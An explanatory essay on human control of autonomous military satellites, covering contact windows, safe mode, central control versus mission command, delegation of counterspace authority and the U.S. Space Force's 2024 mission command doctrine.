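# Human control of autonomous military satellites: central control, mission command and autonomous operation

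## How satellites are commanded and what the forms of command mean

Military satellites carry communications, take pictures, warn of missile launches and broadcast the timing signals that ships, aircraft and weapons use to find their position. For most of the space age, people on the ground have decided nearly everything these satellites do. Armed forces are now installing software that can choose an action and carry it out without waiting for a person, so they must decide which decisions the software may make, who authorises them and who is accountable for them. Most of the published doctrine on the subject is American, and other countries may well do this differently.

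### The spacecraft and the people who run it

A satellite depends on equipment on the ground. *Space Force Doctrine Document 1, The Space Force* (2025), the U.S. Space Force's basic statement of what it does, divides a space system into an orbital segment (the spacecraft), a terrestrial segment (antennas, computers and control rooms) and a link segment (the radio connection between them). An attack on any segment can end the service the system provides.

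The crew works in an operations centre and communicates with the satellite through one or more ground stations. *HoneySat* (López-Morales, Planta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the crew sends up instructions, called telecommands, and the satellite sends back telemetry, which consists of reports on its condition, replies to earlier commands and whatever its instruments have collected. Engineers distinguish the platform, which supplies power, pointing and communications, from the payload, which is the camera, radio relay or other equipment that does the satellite's job.

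Sending a command takes several people. *Shifting Satellite Control Paradigms* (Poole, Bettinger and Reith, 2021) describes the usual routine for changing a satellite's orbit. One member of the operations team writes a script of commands, several others review it, and the operator on duty transmits it at the next scheduled contact. The satellite then processes and executes the script. This hands-on method developed because early satellites had little computing power and each design had its own operating procedures.

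Satellites can carry out commands well after receiving them. Paula Morgan of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which builds robotic spacecraft for NASA, explains in *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* that a command sequence may direct a spacecraft's activities at once or over an extended period. A satellite out of contact is therefore usually still following instructions that people sent earlier.

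If something goes wrong in the meantime, most spacecraft enter safe mode. The onboard software switches off all nonessential equipment, turns the spacecraft to keep its temperature safe, changes to an antenna that does not need precise pointing, and stops the running sequence. It also re-establishes the radio link so that engineers can work out what happened. If no commands arrive at all, a separate routine keeps trying to restore reception until one gets through. Morgan's rule is that the spacecraft should deal with a fault itself only if a response from the ground is not feasible or practical, or if the fault needs a response within a set time. The ground handles all other faults, and in every case it diagnoses the failure and restores normal operations.

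That division suits science missions, which can usually pause. When the Saturn orbiter Cassini went into safe mode, it suspended science data and sent back only engineering data, according to JPL's *Engineers Assessing Cassini Spacecraft*. The Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter stayed in safe mode from August 2009 until December, when engineers brought it out with a series of commands, according to JPL's *Spacecraft Out of Safe Mode* (2009). A missile-warning satellite that went into safe mode during a war would stop providing warnings, so an opponent who knew how to trigger safe mode could disable the satellite without destroying it.

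### How long a satellite is within reach

Signal delay is a small part of the problem of commanding satellites near Earth. A geostationary satellite circles 35,786 km above the equator in step with the Earth's rotation, so it appears fixed in the sky (*5G New Radio Evolution Meets Satellite Communications*, 2019). A radio signal covers that distance in about 0.12 seconds, so a command and its acknowledgement take about a quarter of a second. At 550 km, the one-way delay is under 0.002 seconds. Signals from Cassini took well over an hour to reach Earth. The classic argument for spacecraft autonomy, that the ground is too far away, comes from missions like Cassini and does not apply to military satellites.

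In low orbit the trouble is that the satellite keeps disappearing over the horizon. Cakaj (2021), in *The Parameters Comparison of the “Starlink” LEO Satellites Constellation*, gives the standard formula for the time a satellite takes to go round the Earth in a circular orbit:

T = 2π√(r³/μ)

Here r is the distance from the Earth's centre and μ is a constant for the Earth's gravity, 3.986 × 10⁵ km³/s². For a satellite at 550 km, r is 6,921 km and T is about 96 minutes. When the satellite passes directly over a ground station, it is above the station's horizon for roughly 46 of the 360 degrees of its orbit, or about 12 minutes, ignoring the Earth's rotation. Passes to one side are shorter.

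The usable time is even shorter because hills and buildings block the view near the horizon. According to Cakaj, control stations usually work with satellites only when they are at least 10 degrees above the horizon, which cuts the longest pass at 550 km to about 8 minutes. A higher minimum angle shortens the pass much more. For a satellite at 600 km, *Efficient Transmission Scheme for LEO Satellite-Based NB-IoT* (2024) gives 13 minutes of visibility down to the horizon but only about 4 minutes above 30 degrees.

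According to Cakaj, a low-orbit satellite is in contact with a single ground station six to eight times a day for 5 to 15 minutes each time, a total of half an hour to two hours. On about half of its fifteen or so daily orbits, the satellite never rises above that station's horizon. Satellites in higher orbits stay in view longer. GPS satellites are visible for several hours, compared with about ten minutes for the low-orbit navigation satellites examined in *Insights into Xona Pulsar LEO PNT* (2025), and a geostationary satellite can stay in view permanently.

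Contacting a satellite in view also requires a free antenna, and an operator cannot assume that one will be available on the next pass. GAO's *Satellite Control Network* (2023), a review by the US Congress's audit office, covers the network through which the Space Force and other agencies control many American government satellites. The network had 19 antennas at seven locations and made about 450 contacts a day, and each antenna could contact only one satellite at a time. Between January 2021 and June 2022, schedulers recorded 15,780 contacts that they had to drop because of scheduling conflicts, or about 29 a day, although they could often move or postpone these without difficulty, and a priority list put emergencies and launches ahead of routine checks.

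More ground stations increase the time a satellite is in contact with the ground. So do relay satellites, which pass messages to and from a spacecraft that is out of range of every ground station, though the gain depends a good deal on the relay. *GRINTA* (2026), a proposal for an astronomy satellite at 600 km, estimates that two ground stations would cover about 8 per cent of each orbit, while a relay constellation would cover between 27 and 66 per cent on average. NASA's guide to ground systems for small satellites states that relays can give a satellite in low orbit full-time coverage. NASA's relay satellites in geosynchronous orbit are about 36,000 km up, so a command sent through one takes roughly a quarter of a second to travel to the satellite.

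According to NASA, the relays now in low orbit carry 9.6 kilobits per second or less, while a small satellite can send 3 megabits per second or more straight to the ground. The relays can easily carry a short command, but they may be too slow for the images a person might want to see before approving an action. Large commercial networks could ease this limit. In work supported by the European Space Agency, Garello found that the Starlink and OneWeb constellations can provide excellent connectivity to other spacecraft in low orbit, although they were built for users on the ground. Direct links between satellites also extend reach, since a message can hop from one satellite to the next until it reaches one above a ground station.

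Better links do not settle the matter, for two reasons. First, they cost more. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) treats the extra infrastructure as a clear disadvantage and concludes that satellites in low orbit need more autonomous control instead. Second, an enemy can attack the links, and American doctrine lists operations against the link segment as a form of space warfare. A well-connected satellite might be within reach all day in peacetime but only for a few minutes per pass once someone has jammed the relays, so any grant of authority to software has to work in both conditions.

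### Command, control and intent

To a satellite engineer, a "command" is a message that makes the spacecraft do something, while in military usage "command" is the authority a commander holds over forces and the responsibility for using them to accomplish a mission. Control is the means of directing those forces and adjusting what they do, which includes noticing and correcting departures from what the commander wanted. The Space Force follows joint American doctrine in defining "command and control" as a properly designated commander's exercise of authority and direction over forces in accomplishing a mission.

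A junior operator may have the password, the antenna and the skill to move a satellite but lack the authority to do it. An intruder may also have the means without the authority. López-Morales and colleagues point out that an attacker who can send valid telecommands can take over a mission completely. The organisation behind the radio link has to make sure that every instruction sent over it comes from an authorised person.

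Armed forces can distribute that authority in different ways. Under central control, a high headquarters makes the decisions and lower units carry them out. Under mission command, subordinates decide how to do a task, guided by the commander's intent, a short statement of the mission's purpose, desired end state and limits. The Space Force has adopted mission command and written its own rules for delegating authority. It expects the commander's guidance to cover the end goal, the reasons for it and any boundaries.

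If an unknown object drifts towards a communications satellite, a crew under central control reports it, headquarters weighs the options and orders a particular manoeuvre, and the crew transmits the command. Under mission command, the crew already knows that the satellite must keep serving forces in a certain region, use only a limited amount of propellant and not approach another country's spacecraft. The crew chooses the manoeuvre and reports afterwards. This lets the crew respond while a manoeuvre is still useful, but headquarters can't weigh the case beforehand, including any political consequences the crew could not see.

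Mission command developed in the Prussian army of the nineteenth century. Napoleon's victories over Prussia at Jena and Auerstedt in 1806 discredited an officer corps that relied on rigid drill and waited for orders. Helmuth von Moltke, who led the Prussian general staff from 1857 to 1888, commanded armies too large and widely spread for one headquarters to direct in detail. The telegraph reached his senior commanders but could not keep up with troops on the move. So he kept orders short, told subordinates what he wanted to achieve and left the method to them. The German infantry regulations of 1888 made this approach official, and the name *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission tactics", came into use in the debates of the following years. The American and British armies took up the idea in earnest in the 1980s, when they were planning to fight a larger Soviet force. Satellite operators face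 a similar difficulty to Moltke's, because they cannot always reach a satellite in time to direct it. His solution relied on years of shared training, which let a general predict how his officers would read an order. It is much less clear what would let an operator predict how software will interpret one.

### What people keep and what software takes over

The usual way of describing a person's place in an automated decision is by reference to a loop:

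- A human is in the loop when a person must approve each action before the machine takes it.
- A human is on the loop when the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
- A human is out of the loop when no person can intervene in time.

A team that writes, reviews and sends each script is using human-in-the-loop control. Poole and colleagues expect very large constellations to push operators towards a different arrangement, in which a small team monitors key events and responds when the satellites cannot resolve a problem themselves.

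Whether a person is on the loop can change during a single orbit, because it requires that telemetry is coming down and a stop command can go up. With one ground station and no relay, the operator of a satellite in low orbit has both for only a few minutes per pass. During the rest of the orbit, the operator cannot stop an action unless the software holds it until the next contact. People approve every command in a stored sequence, but they approve it for the conditions they expect, and they may be unable to cancel it by the time it runs.

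Approval does not guarantee that anyone has thought about the decision. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) cites an American statement to international talks on autonomous weapons that an operator who presses a button by reflex to approve each strike a weapon recommends would exercise little, if any, judgment over the use of force. A satellite crew with eight minutes of contact and a queue of other tasks could easily start approving recommendations in the same way.

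Writers on autonomy disagree about where automation ends. Firlej and Taeihagh report that the literature often calls a simple mechanical response "automatic" and a more complex, rule-based system "automated", and reserves "autonomous" for machines with some ability to learn. They add that many real machines fall in between. Poole and colleagues define automation as repeating set tasks and autonomy as letting the satellite make changes with little or no human involvement, so by their definition software can be autonomous without learning anything.

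Authority over a satellite depends partly on whether its software follows fixed rules or chooses among actions. Morgan's fault protection follows fixed rules. A monitor compares a measurement with a preset value, in some designs counts how many times in a row it is out of bounds, and then requests a response that engineers wrote beforehand. Someone can read and approve the whole list of responses before launch. The designers also assume that only one fault happens at a time, partly to keep the system's actions predictable. Software that chooses among actions might be given a dozen areas to photograph, limited power and a cloud forecast, then compare thousands of possible schedules and pick one that nobody has seen. A commander can approve its goals and limits but cannot read everything it might do, which is much closer to the position of a general under mission command. Finer scales of spacecraft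 autonomy build on the same distinction between following rules and choosing.

How much this matters depends on what the software is deciding. Upkeep includes managing a satellite's power, temperature, pointing and position in orbit. Much of this work has already moved on board, and Poole and colleagues argue that in very large constellations each satellite will have to correct its own position, because there will not be enough ground contacts for all of them. Mission tasks are the work the satellite exists to do, and they involve choosing which area to photograph, which users get a communications channel or which object to track. A bad choice here can leave troops without a warning or a link they were counting on. The use of force includes acts such as jamming or damaging another satellite, or firing an interceptor at a missile. Governments have insisted on human judgment most clearly for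 these decisions.

A single satellite may perform different functions with different degrees of autonomy, as other weapons already do. Firlej and Taeihagh compare precision-guided munitions, which can move and trigger by themselves while people choose the targets, with a sentry gun that detects targets by itself but does not fire by itself. Calling a whole satellite "autonomous" therefore gives little information about which decisions people make and which the satellite makes.

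Upkeep, mission tasks and force are harder to separate in orbit than they sound, because the same hardware can serve all three. A short engine burn may keep a satellite in its assigned place, bring its camera close enough to inspect a neighbour, or put it on a collision course with that neighbour. The Space Force defines orbital warfare as combat operations that use "fires, movement, and maneuver", so in American doctrine moving a satellite can be an act of war. Permission to use the engine for upkeep is safe only if it also limits where the satellite may go and how close it may come to other objects.

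## Central control: why decisions about American military satellites stayed at the top

For most of the space age, the president, the secretary of defense and a few senior headquarters made the important decisions about American military satellites. This practice began because of the jobs the early satellites did, and it has lasted because several features of satellites still make delegation risky.

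### The nuclear inheritance

A Soviet intercontinental missile would have taken about half an hour to reach the United States. From 1970, American infrared satellites in geostationary orbit could detect the hot exhaust of a launch. The headquarters that received their reports had to tell the president quickly whether an attack was under way, since only the president could order nuclear retaliation. Other satellites carried messages between the national leadership and the nuclear forces. Officers had little discretion, because moving a warning satellite on their own judgement might have deprived the president of warning for part of that half-hour.

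Officials in Washington also controlled reconnaissance satellites. The government did not acknowledge the office that ran them until 1992. Such satellites let each superpower check that the other was keeping to arms control treaties. In 1972 both governments promised not to interfere with the systems used for these checks, so jamming a single Soviet satellite could have broken a treaty.

Attacking a satellite carried a worse danger. Officials feared that an opponent who lost its missile-warning or nuclear communications satellites would expect a nuclear strike to follow, according to Breaking Defense's *US loosens some rules for offensive counterspace ops, wargaming*, a May 2025 report based on more than a dozen sources. The officials concluded that deciding to destroy such a satellite deserved the same consideration as deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

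The published doctrine of the nuclear powers gives that fear some support. *Escalation Risks at the Space–Nuclear Nexus* (Raju and Wan, 2024), a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, compares American, Russian and Chinese documents. The United States' 2018 nuclear policy counted attacks on its nuclear command and warning systems among the "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks" that its nuclear weapons are meant to deter. Russia's 2014 military doctrine lists disruption of its missile-warning systems as a military threat, and its 2020 principles on nuclear deterrence allow a nuclear response to attacks on sites that its nuclear forces need to retaliate. Raju and Wan think a state that lost its early-warning satellites would probably assume a first strike was coming and might fire its own missiles before they could be destroyed.

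This is an inference from documents that governments keep vague on purpose, but the vagueness is itself a reason to make such decisions at the top. Raju and Wan point out that the real threshold depends on the circumstances and the leaders involved, which a satellite crew cannot judge. Early-warning satellites also now support conventional weapons, so a commander who blinded one to protect ships from conventional missiles might appear to be preparing a nuclear attack. An uncoordinated close approach to such a satellite could cause the same alarm by accident.

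### Reasons that have little to do with nuclear weapons

Even an unarmed manoeuvre can become a diplomatic matter. Raju and Wan report that China has complained at the United Nations about American satellites closing in on other spacecraft. The United States has also manoeuvred satellites with allies. It and Britain brought two satellites close together in a joint operation in late 2025, and it did something similar with France soon afterwards, according to DVIDS's *S4S commander at Space Symposium* (2026), a US military news report. A crew that moved its satellite during such an operation would be acting for both governments.

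A manoeuvre also uses propellant that most satellites can never replace. The mass of propellant m that an engine burns follows from the rocket equation:

m = m₀(1 − e^(−Δv/vₑ))

Here m₀ is the satellite's mass before the burn, Δv is the change in its speed and vₑ is the speed of the exhaust. A geostationary satellite needs a total Δv of roughly 50 metres per second each year to hold its position. For a 2,000 kg satellite whose exhaust leaves at 3 km per second, that uses about 33 kg of propellant. Dodging a threat with a burn of the same size uses another 33 kg and shortens the satellite's working life by about a year. The crew on duty sees the threat, but somebody else has to do without the satellite at the end of its life, so a headquarters is better placed to weigh the threat against the lost year of service.

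However, headquarters can be too careful with fuel. General Stephen Whiting leads US Space Command, the headquarters that runs American military operations in space with forces from the Space Force and other services. In August 2026 he complained of a "psychology of scarcity" in which saving fuel often takes priority over the manoeuvres a commander wants, according to Defense Daily's *SPACECOM Officials See Use For, And Threat From, Space Fires*.

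Satellites are also scarce, and losing one may leave a gap for years while a manufacturer builds a replacement and a rocket becomes available. *Mission Command in a Multi-Domain Littoral Environment*, Charles Miller's paper for the Australian Army's research centre, is mostly about coastal warfare, but it describes space assets as rare and expensive national-level capabilities whose control cannot usefully pass to lower-level tactical commanders.

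Finally, several commands usually depend on the same satellite. If the crew of a communications satellite gives more capacity to forces in the Pacific, forces in the Middle East may lose theirs, and neither the crew nor the Pacific commander can judge how much that loss matters. GPS also has users outside the armed forces, including banks, telephone networks and rescue services. Somebody has to settle these competing claims, and a single space component under Space Command serves the whole joint force.

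Some of these reasons are weakening. Whiting has asked for ways to refuel satellites in orbit, and large constellations make the loss of any one satellite matter less. His deputy, Lieutenant General Richard Zellmann, said he would encourage adversaries to try shooting down 10,000 satellites one by one. Cheaper satellites and more fuel would make it safer to leave routine manoeuvres to crews or software. They would do much less to reduce political consequences or competition between commands for the same service, so I expect those two reasons to last longest.

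### Who may order an attack in space

The tightest control has always applied to attacks on other countries' satellites. Breaking Defense traces presidential control of anti-satellite weapons to at least the Clinton administration. The United States had then tested only two ways of destroying a satellite, a nuclear explosion in space and a missile fired from an F-15 fighter. The restriction was aimed mainly at destructive missiles, and later administrations extended it to other kinds of interference.

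Public policy shows traces of the rule. In 1996 the Clinton administration wrote that American forces would deny adversaries freedom of action in space "if directed", and a senior officer of the time told Breaking Defense that the phrase reflected the president's control. George W. Bush's administration kept the phrase in 2006. The Obama administration changed it to "if necessary" in 2010, and that wording remained in 2020 and 2024. Nobody has publicly explained the change, so it is weak evidence that anyone lower down gained authority.

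Breaking Defense's sources gave better evidence of a change. They said the government had gradually relaxed the requirement for case-by-case approval over about a decade for some temporary or reversible actions, such as jamming a satellite's signals or dazzling its sensors with a laser. This sped up after the government re-established Space Command in 2019. In the summer of 2024, Biden administration officials were still debating whether to delegate authority to use offensive weapons to Space Command's commander.

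None of the sources described any such relaxation for a physical attack that destroys a satellite, which still needed approval from the president, the secretary of defense or both. One former Pentagon official said nobody had delegated that authority before 2020, but that statement doesn't cover the years since. The rules are classified, and several of the people who spoke to Breaking Defense wanted commanders to have more freedom. The Breaking Defense report is therefore more reliable on the direction of change than on its extent.

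John Plumb, who ran space policy at the Pentagon under Biden, said on the record that military planners can now include space warfare in their ordinary war plans and wargames. Previously, a few people with special clearances planned offensive space operations separately. Under the new procedure, the secretary of defense approves a war plan that contains specific effects in space. If the government later orders the plan into action, that order also approves those effects, and the head of Space Command can choose when to use them.

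This is a form of conditional authority, which is permission to take a named action only when stated conditions are met. Civilian leaders still make the decision, but they may make it months or years ahead, without knowing exactly what the situation will be. In return, the commander does not have to ask again during a war. Plumb would not say whether the plans can include destructive strikes.

Rules of engagement, which govern when and how the military may use force, also limit what commanders can decide. Scott Pace, a former head of the National Space Council, told Breaking Defense that standing rules apply in peacetime and let commanders act in self-defence against an imminent threat, while operational rules apply during a conflict and can change as it develops. The standing rules date largely from 2005 and include an instruction to minimise debris in space. Space Force leaders want both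 sets loosened. In a framework published in April 2025, the service warned that overly restrictive rules could make its personnel hesitate and wait for approval while the joint force was in danger.

In August 2026 Zellmann said that Space Command had decentralised ground-based jamming of satellite communications so that other commands could time it to suit their own operations. He said Space Command would keep control of the planned missile interceptors in orbit and of combat between satellites. This split largely fits the reasons for central control, because a jammer's effects are usually local and end when someone switches it off.

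In September 2026 Troy Meink, the secretary of the Air Force, announced that the United States has weapons in orbit. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US orbital weapons acknowledgement a "landmark" move, US Space Command official says*, called this the strongest admission yet by a Pentagon official. A Space Force spokesperson said the weapons can be used at the direction of combatant commands, the joint headquarters responsible for a region or a domain, according to Hindustan Times' *US says it has weapons in orbit*. A combatant command would therefore give the order, but it could be acting on approval that the president had already given. Neither statement mentions a change in who must approve the destruction of a satellite.

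The national leadership also sets limits on testing. In 2022 the United States pledged not to test ground-launched missiles that destroy satellites. Whiting said in August 2026 that the ban on such debris-producing tests was still in force and that his command would work within it, according to ExecutiveGov's *Space Command Prioritizes Space Fires, Counter-pLEO*.

### What can be said about China

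China's armed forces belong to the Communist Party. Commanders share authority with political commissars, Party committees settle major decisions, and the Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi Jinping, is at the top. In 2015 China put its military space and cyber units into a new Strategic Support Force. It dissolved that force in 2024 and moved the space units to an Aerospace Force directly under the commission.

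This structure suggests tight central control, but it reveals little about what a Chinese satellite crew may do without asking permission. Raju and Wan describe China's space doctrine as relatively opaque compared with that of the United States or Russia. They also cite experts who find in Chinese writings on space the idea of "proactive defence", which includes acting first on warning of an attack. Such a policy would need somebody to decide quickly, and it is not clear who would.

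On paper, China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first rules out one way an attack on its satellites could lead to nuclear war. Its leaders would still have reason to keep control of their own attacks on satellites, because the danger also depends on how Washington would react to losing a warning satellite.

### How central control might perform in a war

Most decisions about satellites concern more ordinary matters than attack, such as which unit gets extra communications capacity. In *Space Command and Control in a Contested Environment*, Ryan Lombardo (2024) examined how the American system would handle these decisions in wartime. He wrote the study as a Space Force major studying at the Air Force's staff college, so it is not official policy.

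The system he describes directs space units through a tasking order. The commander of Space Command usually delegates day-to-day direction of the units to a component commander, whose operations centre turns that commander's guidance into a directive, then a master plan, then specific tasks for each unit. The cycle normally takes 30 days, though the centre can speed it up in a conflict. Units carry out the order as written and need the centre's approval to depart from it. A regional command that needs extra support sends a request, and the centre decides whether it can help and which unit should do so.

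Lombardo wrote four fictional wars set in 2029 and followed requests through this system:

- In a war over Taiwan, early warning gives the operations centre time to draft an order, and it responds quickly to the first Chinese jamming. Later, Chinese lasers blind reconnaissance satellites, and new taskings arrive so slowly that several operations go ahead without them. Meanwhile, communications crews obey an old instruction to avoid a Chinese satellite moving among theirs, which disrupts the jam-resistant links that forces in the Pacific need.
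- In a war with Russia, the attack comes as a surprise, and Russian troops gain ground while the first order works its way through the system. Six months later, a Russian missile destroys a reconnaissance satellite and fills low orbit with debris. The component commander abandons the usual process and tells every unit to save its satellites while keeping up what service it can.
- In a campaign against the Houthis in Yemen, the centre answers the first request about jamming within a day and gets faster with practice. After about two months, the regional command's small space staff can no longer keep working around the clock, and delays grow again. A cyberattack on satellite control then holds up operations for several days.
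- In a renewed Korean war, ground forces lose satellite communications and GPS for several days while requests go through, and North Korean troops reach the outskirts of Seoul. North Korea later explodes a nuclear weapon in low orbit. Crews follow their standing orders to protect their satellites, and much of the reconnaissance service disappears for weeks.

The process worked best when planners had foreseen the problem, as in the opening days over Taiwan, and badly when something new happened. The old instruction to avoid the Chinese satellite shows that a written order can do harm because nobody has updated it, and software that follows an outdated rule would fail in the same way.

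Lombardo concluded that the present structure would probably cope with Iran or North Korea but would be a serious hindrance against China or Russia. He made four recommendations:

1. Space Command should adopt mission command.
2. It should replace the tasking order, as its main instrument, with a mission order that gives units the situation, the purpose and the commander's intent, keeping the old order at most for very specific tasks.
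3. It should invest in the Pentagon's programme for sharing data across the services, so that space units can coordinate with one another directly.
4. It should consider deployable teams to reinforce overworked command staffs. Lombardo thought these might be unnecessary if the other changes worked.

The third recommendation comes from a weakness in the Russian scenario. The component commander's broad order helped save satellites, but the units had no good way to coordinate because they had always relied on the centre to do it.

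These scenarios are useful for finding weak points, but they cannot show how long real decisions would take, because Lombardo chose the events and the delays himself. He also assumed that units follow doctrine as written, whereas real crews might improvise. The study makes a reasonable case that central control is slow, but it hardly tests the reasons for having it. Lombardo did not run the same scenarios under mission command to see what would go wrong, and none of the four shows a crew with more freedom wasting fuel, taking a service away from another command or alarming a nuclear power.

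### Better data, AI and the case for recentralising

One way to deal with a slow headquarters is to make it faster, and Miller sets out the argument for armies in general. Modern sensors and communications let commanders see and reach their subordinates far better than Moltke could, which weakens Moltke's reason for delegating. Aircraft, ships, cyber units and satellites must also now act together. Miller cites the economists Wouter Dessein and Tano Santos, who argue that decentralised organisations adapt better to surprises but find it harder to coordinate, so the right balance depends on whether an organisation needs adaptability or coordination more.

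His example is a cyberattack that briefly disables an enemy's satellite reconnaissance. Artillery, aircraft and ground forces must act together during that time, and a unit that acts early may spoil the opportunity or be destroyed. The need for speed favours central control here because many units have to move at once, but it favours delegation when a single satellite has to avoid an approaching object.

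AI could strengthen the case for central control. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, an article on AI and mission command, describes systems that filter large volumes of sensor data, combine the data into one picture and compare possible courses of action. A general with such tools could follow many more units. The article also warns of micromanagement and of automation bias, the habit of approving a system's recommendations reflexively. A headquarters directing hundreds of satellites would be just as prone to this bias as a busy satellite crew.

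The argument for recentralising is stronger for satellites than for infantry. A platoon leader can see ground that the general cannot, but a satellite's crew sits in a control room and knows the satellite mainly through telemetry, which a headquarters could also receive. The crew still has experience of how its satellite behaves. When the satellite is out of contact, though, only its onboard software has current data, and faster processing on the ground cannot change that.

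An enemy can also attack the headquarters and its communications links. Miller, who broadly favours more central control in coastal warfare, accepts that an opponent could cut, hack or spoof communications, and that one person can absorb only so much information. He wants forces to train for both styles and switch between them. Zellmann warned that even a constellation of 10,000 satellites depends on a small number of ground sites, which cheap attack drones could find and destroy. He wants more ground sites, spread more widely. Extra antennas would not help, though, if everyone allowed to make decisions worked in one building. If that building lost its links, every crew and satellite waiting for approval would have to rely on instructions it already had.

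## Mission command: the Space Force doctrine of 2024

Lombardo wanted Space Command to adopt mission command, and in the same year the U.S. Space Force made it the official service-wide approach. *Space Doctrine Publication 6-0, Mission Command*, published in November 2024, explains to Guardians, the service's members, how commanders should delegate authority and how subordinates should use it.

The publication is advice, and the Space Force expects commanders to apply it flexibly. The Space Force trains and equips units, but they operate under joint commanders such as the head of Space Command. Space Force doctrine therefore cannot give a crew any authority that a joint commander, the secretary of defense or the president has kept.

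General B. Chance Saltzman, as head of the U.S. Space Force, had already argued for this approach in *Mission Command* (2023), a short note to all personnel. He called the standard joint definition, decentralised execution based on mission-type orders, too simple. In his view, a commander who tells subordinates how to do a task "is not really executing mission command". He added that mission-type orders are not "fire and forget", because people at every level keep reporting what they learn and the commander updates the intent when the situation changes.

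### The case against central control

The U.S. Space Force traces central control to the strategic missions of the Cold War and considers it inadequate for competition with a major power. It gives four main reasons:

- As operations become more complex, a headquarters that keeps most decisions may decide late or badly.
- Space units now work with allies, civilian agencies and companies, so it is harder to know which information matters and who needs it.
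- An enemy can delay, disrupt, falsify or block the communications that carry this information.
- A headquarters that makes most of the decisions is a rewarding target.

These arguments are reasonable, but the Space Force gives no figures for how long decisions take now or how much time delegation would save. Lombardo's wars are fictional, so they cannot be used to measure either.

The Space Force accepts that politics, fuel and the scarcity of satellites have given headquarters good reasons to keep control of decisions, and that few units have a complete picture of what is happening around their satellites. It treats these problems as obstacles that vary from case to case, and it wants commanders to keep reducing them.

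### The seven principles

The doctrine rests on seven principles:

1. **Competence.** Units train until they can do their tasks well, and commanders keep assessing whether they can.
2. **Mutual trust.** Commanders rely on their subordinates, and subordinates expect the commander to stand by the outcome of their decisions.
3. **Risk acceptance.** Commanders accept the risks of delegating in exchange for the initiative it allows. Everyone works from the same assessment of those risks.
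4. **Shared understanding.** People at every level have a common picture of the situation and know who may do what.
5. **Commander's intent.** The commander's statement includes constraints, which require an action, and restraints, which forbid one.
6. **Mission-type orders.** Orders explain the purpose and leave as much of the method as possible to subordinates, while keeping units out of one another's way.
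7. **Disciplined initiative.** Subordinates act without waiting for instructions when the plan no longer works, but stay within their authority and the commander's intent.

The Space Force describes disciplined initiative as the outcome of the other six principles. An example from missile warning shows how that might work. A small space team in a regional operations centre learned that an enemy was planning to attack several scattered friendly sites. The team checked whether these sites would receive missile warnings through lower headquarters, as was usually assumed, and found that they were not in the warning network. It set up and rehearsed a new procedure through army and air force liaison officers. A few months later, infrared satellites detected more than a dozen ballistic missiles. The team warned the troops at the targeted site in time for them to take shelter, and nobody died.

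Nobody had ordered the team to check the network. But the team knew that the commander prioritized threats against the troops and that warning the troops was one of its tasks, so it could be confident that the change was what the commander wanted.

This trust takes time to develop. The Space Force advises commanders to train alongside their subordinates when risk is low or there is plenty of time, and to loosen control gradually. Subordinates gain experience solving problems, and the commander learns what they can do. Commanders who make every decision themselves in peacetime miss this chance to learn whom they can trust in a war.

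### How far a commander should delegate

The U.S. Space Force describes a spectrum from minimum to maximum decentralisation. For each operation, a commander decides how much to decentralise, weighing resilience, adaptability and responsiveness against efficiency, cost and precision. The commander may delegate some authorities and keep others.

How much to delegate depends on several factors. A well-trained crew can take on more decisions than an inexperienced one. Threats to headquarters or its communications favour delegation, because a crew that needs permission may be unable to reach anyone. Fast-changing circumstances also favour delegation, while political sensitivity usually favours keeping decisions higher up. When an adversary does something new, the case for delegation is less clear, because the crew may notice it first but headquarters may be better able to judge what it means.

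When several units support a fight between satellites, they may need detailed direction to avoid interfering with one another. A unit that provides navigation signals rarely needs close coordination and should be able to keep working under its existing orders.

The Space Force warns that transferring control can be challenging, and it often prefers to make the change as operations begin to move towards conflict. In its 2025 basic doctrine, it adds that taking an occasional high-risk decision at a higher level is far easier than starting to delegate in the middle of intense operations. Miller wanted forces to practise both styles and switch between them. The Space Force's advice implies that a force should start by making decisions at a low level and pass the exceptions up.

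The spectrum is hard to reconcile with Saltzman's 2023 note. By his test, a commander who gives detailed directions during a fight in orbit is not practising mission command, but under the 2024 doctrine that commander may be using good judgement. The newer position is more practical but hard to enforce, because a commander can defend almost any degree of central control as suited to the circumstances.

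### Six kinds of risk

Before delegating a decision, a commander has to consider what could go wrong. The U.S. Space Force names six categories of risk:

- **Risk to mission:** the operation may fail.
- **Risk to force:** the service may lose people or equipment, including satellites.
- **Risk of escalation:** an action may widen or intensify a conflict unintentionally.
- **Risk to program protection:** an action may reveal a secret capability or technique.
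- **Risk to partnerships:** an ally, company or international body may withdraw its support.
- **Risk of intelligence loss:** an action may sacrifice a source of information.

The Space Force notes that a defensive operation meant to protect a satellite may cause escalation, depending on the state of hostilities. Suppose an unidentified spacecraft approaches an American satellite, and the satellite's crew can jam the spacecraft's control link. A crew that considered only the risk to its own satellite would probably jam the link. Jamming might protect the satellite, but if the spacecraft was only taking pictures, the United States would have made the first hostile move.

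The problem gets harder when the risks fall on different people. In the doctrine's example, one combatant commander is willing to lose a spacecraft tomorrow if using it today protects troops in a critical battle. Another objects because they will need the same spacecraft for months. An intelligence agency is concerned that defending the spacecraft would reveal important sources and methods. None of the three can accept the risk on behalf of the other two, so the decision quickly moves up to the national level.

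The Space Force gives no formula for weighing one category against another, and it probably could not. It concludes that such conflicts prevent commanders from delegating some authorities, but that commanders can still delegate others. The categories help a commander find the decisions that affect only one unit, which are the easiest to delegate.

### How authority reaches a crew

Authority normally starts with an order. The standard American format has five paragraphs, covering the situation, the mission, its execution, administration and logistics, and command and communications. Orders come in nine types, from a warning that a task is coming to an instruction to carry it out. The U.S. Space Force treats "mission-type order" as a way of writing any of the nine, so that the order mainly describes what counts as success and leaves the details to the unit.

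In one example, an electronic warfare crew decided how to carry out an attack, while higher headquarters controlled when it could happen. The crew received a short-notice mission to interfere with a satellite. It confirmed the target with an intelligence agency, selected the frequencies and power, and planned for problems such as the target being in an unexpected position. Then other satellites, which the crew was not meant to affect, moved. Headquarters sent a short follow-up order changing the permitted time, and the crew commander revised the plan.

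The U.S. Space Force's *United States Space Force Command and Control* (2026), a memorandum dated 26 June, adds binding rules for issuing orders. Each unit must name one office to coordinate them, obtain a legal review and keep an archive. The commander, or someone the commander has formally appointed, must approve the final text. Units must also have a main method of sending orders and three fallbacks.

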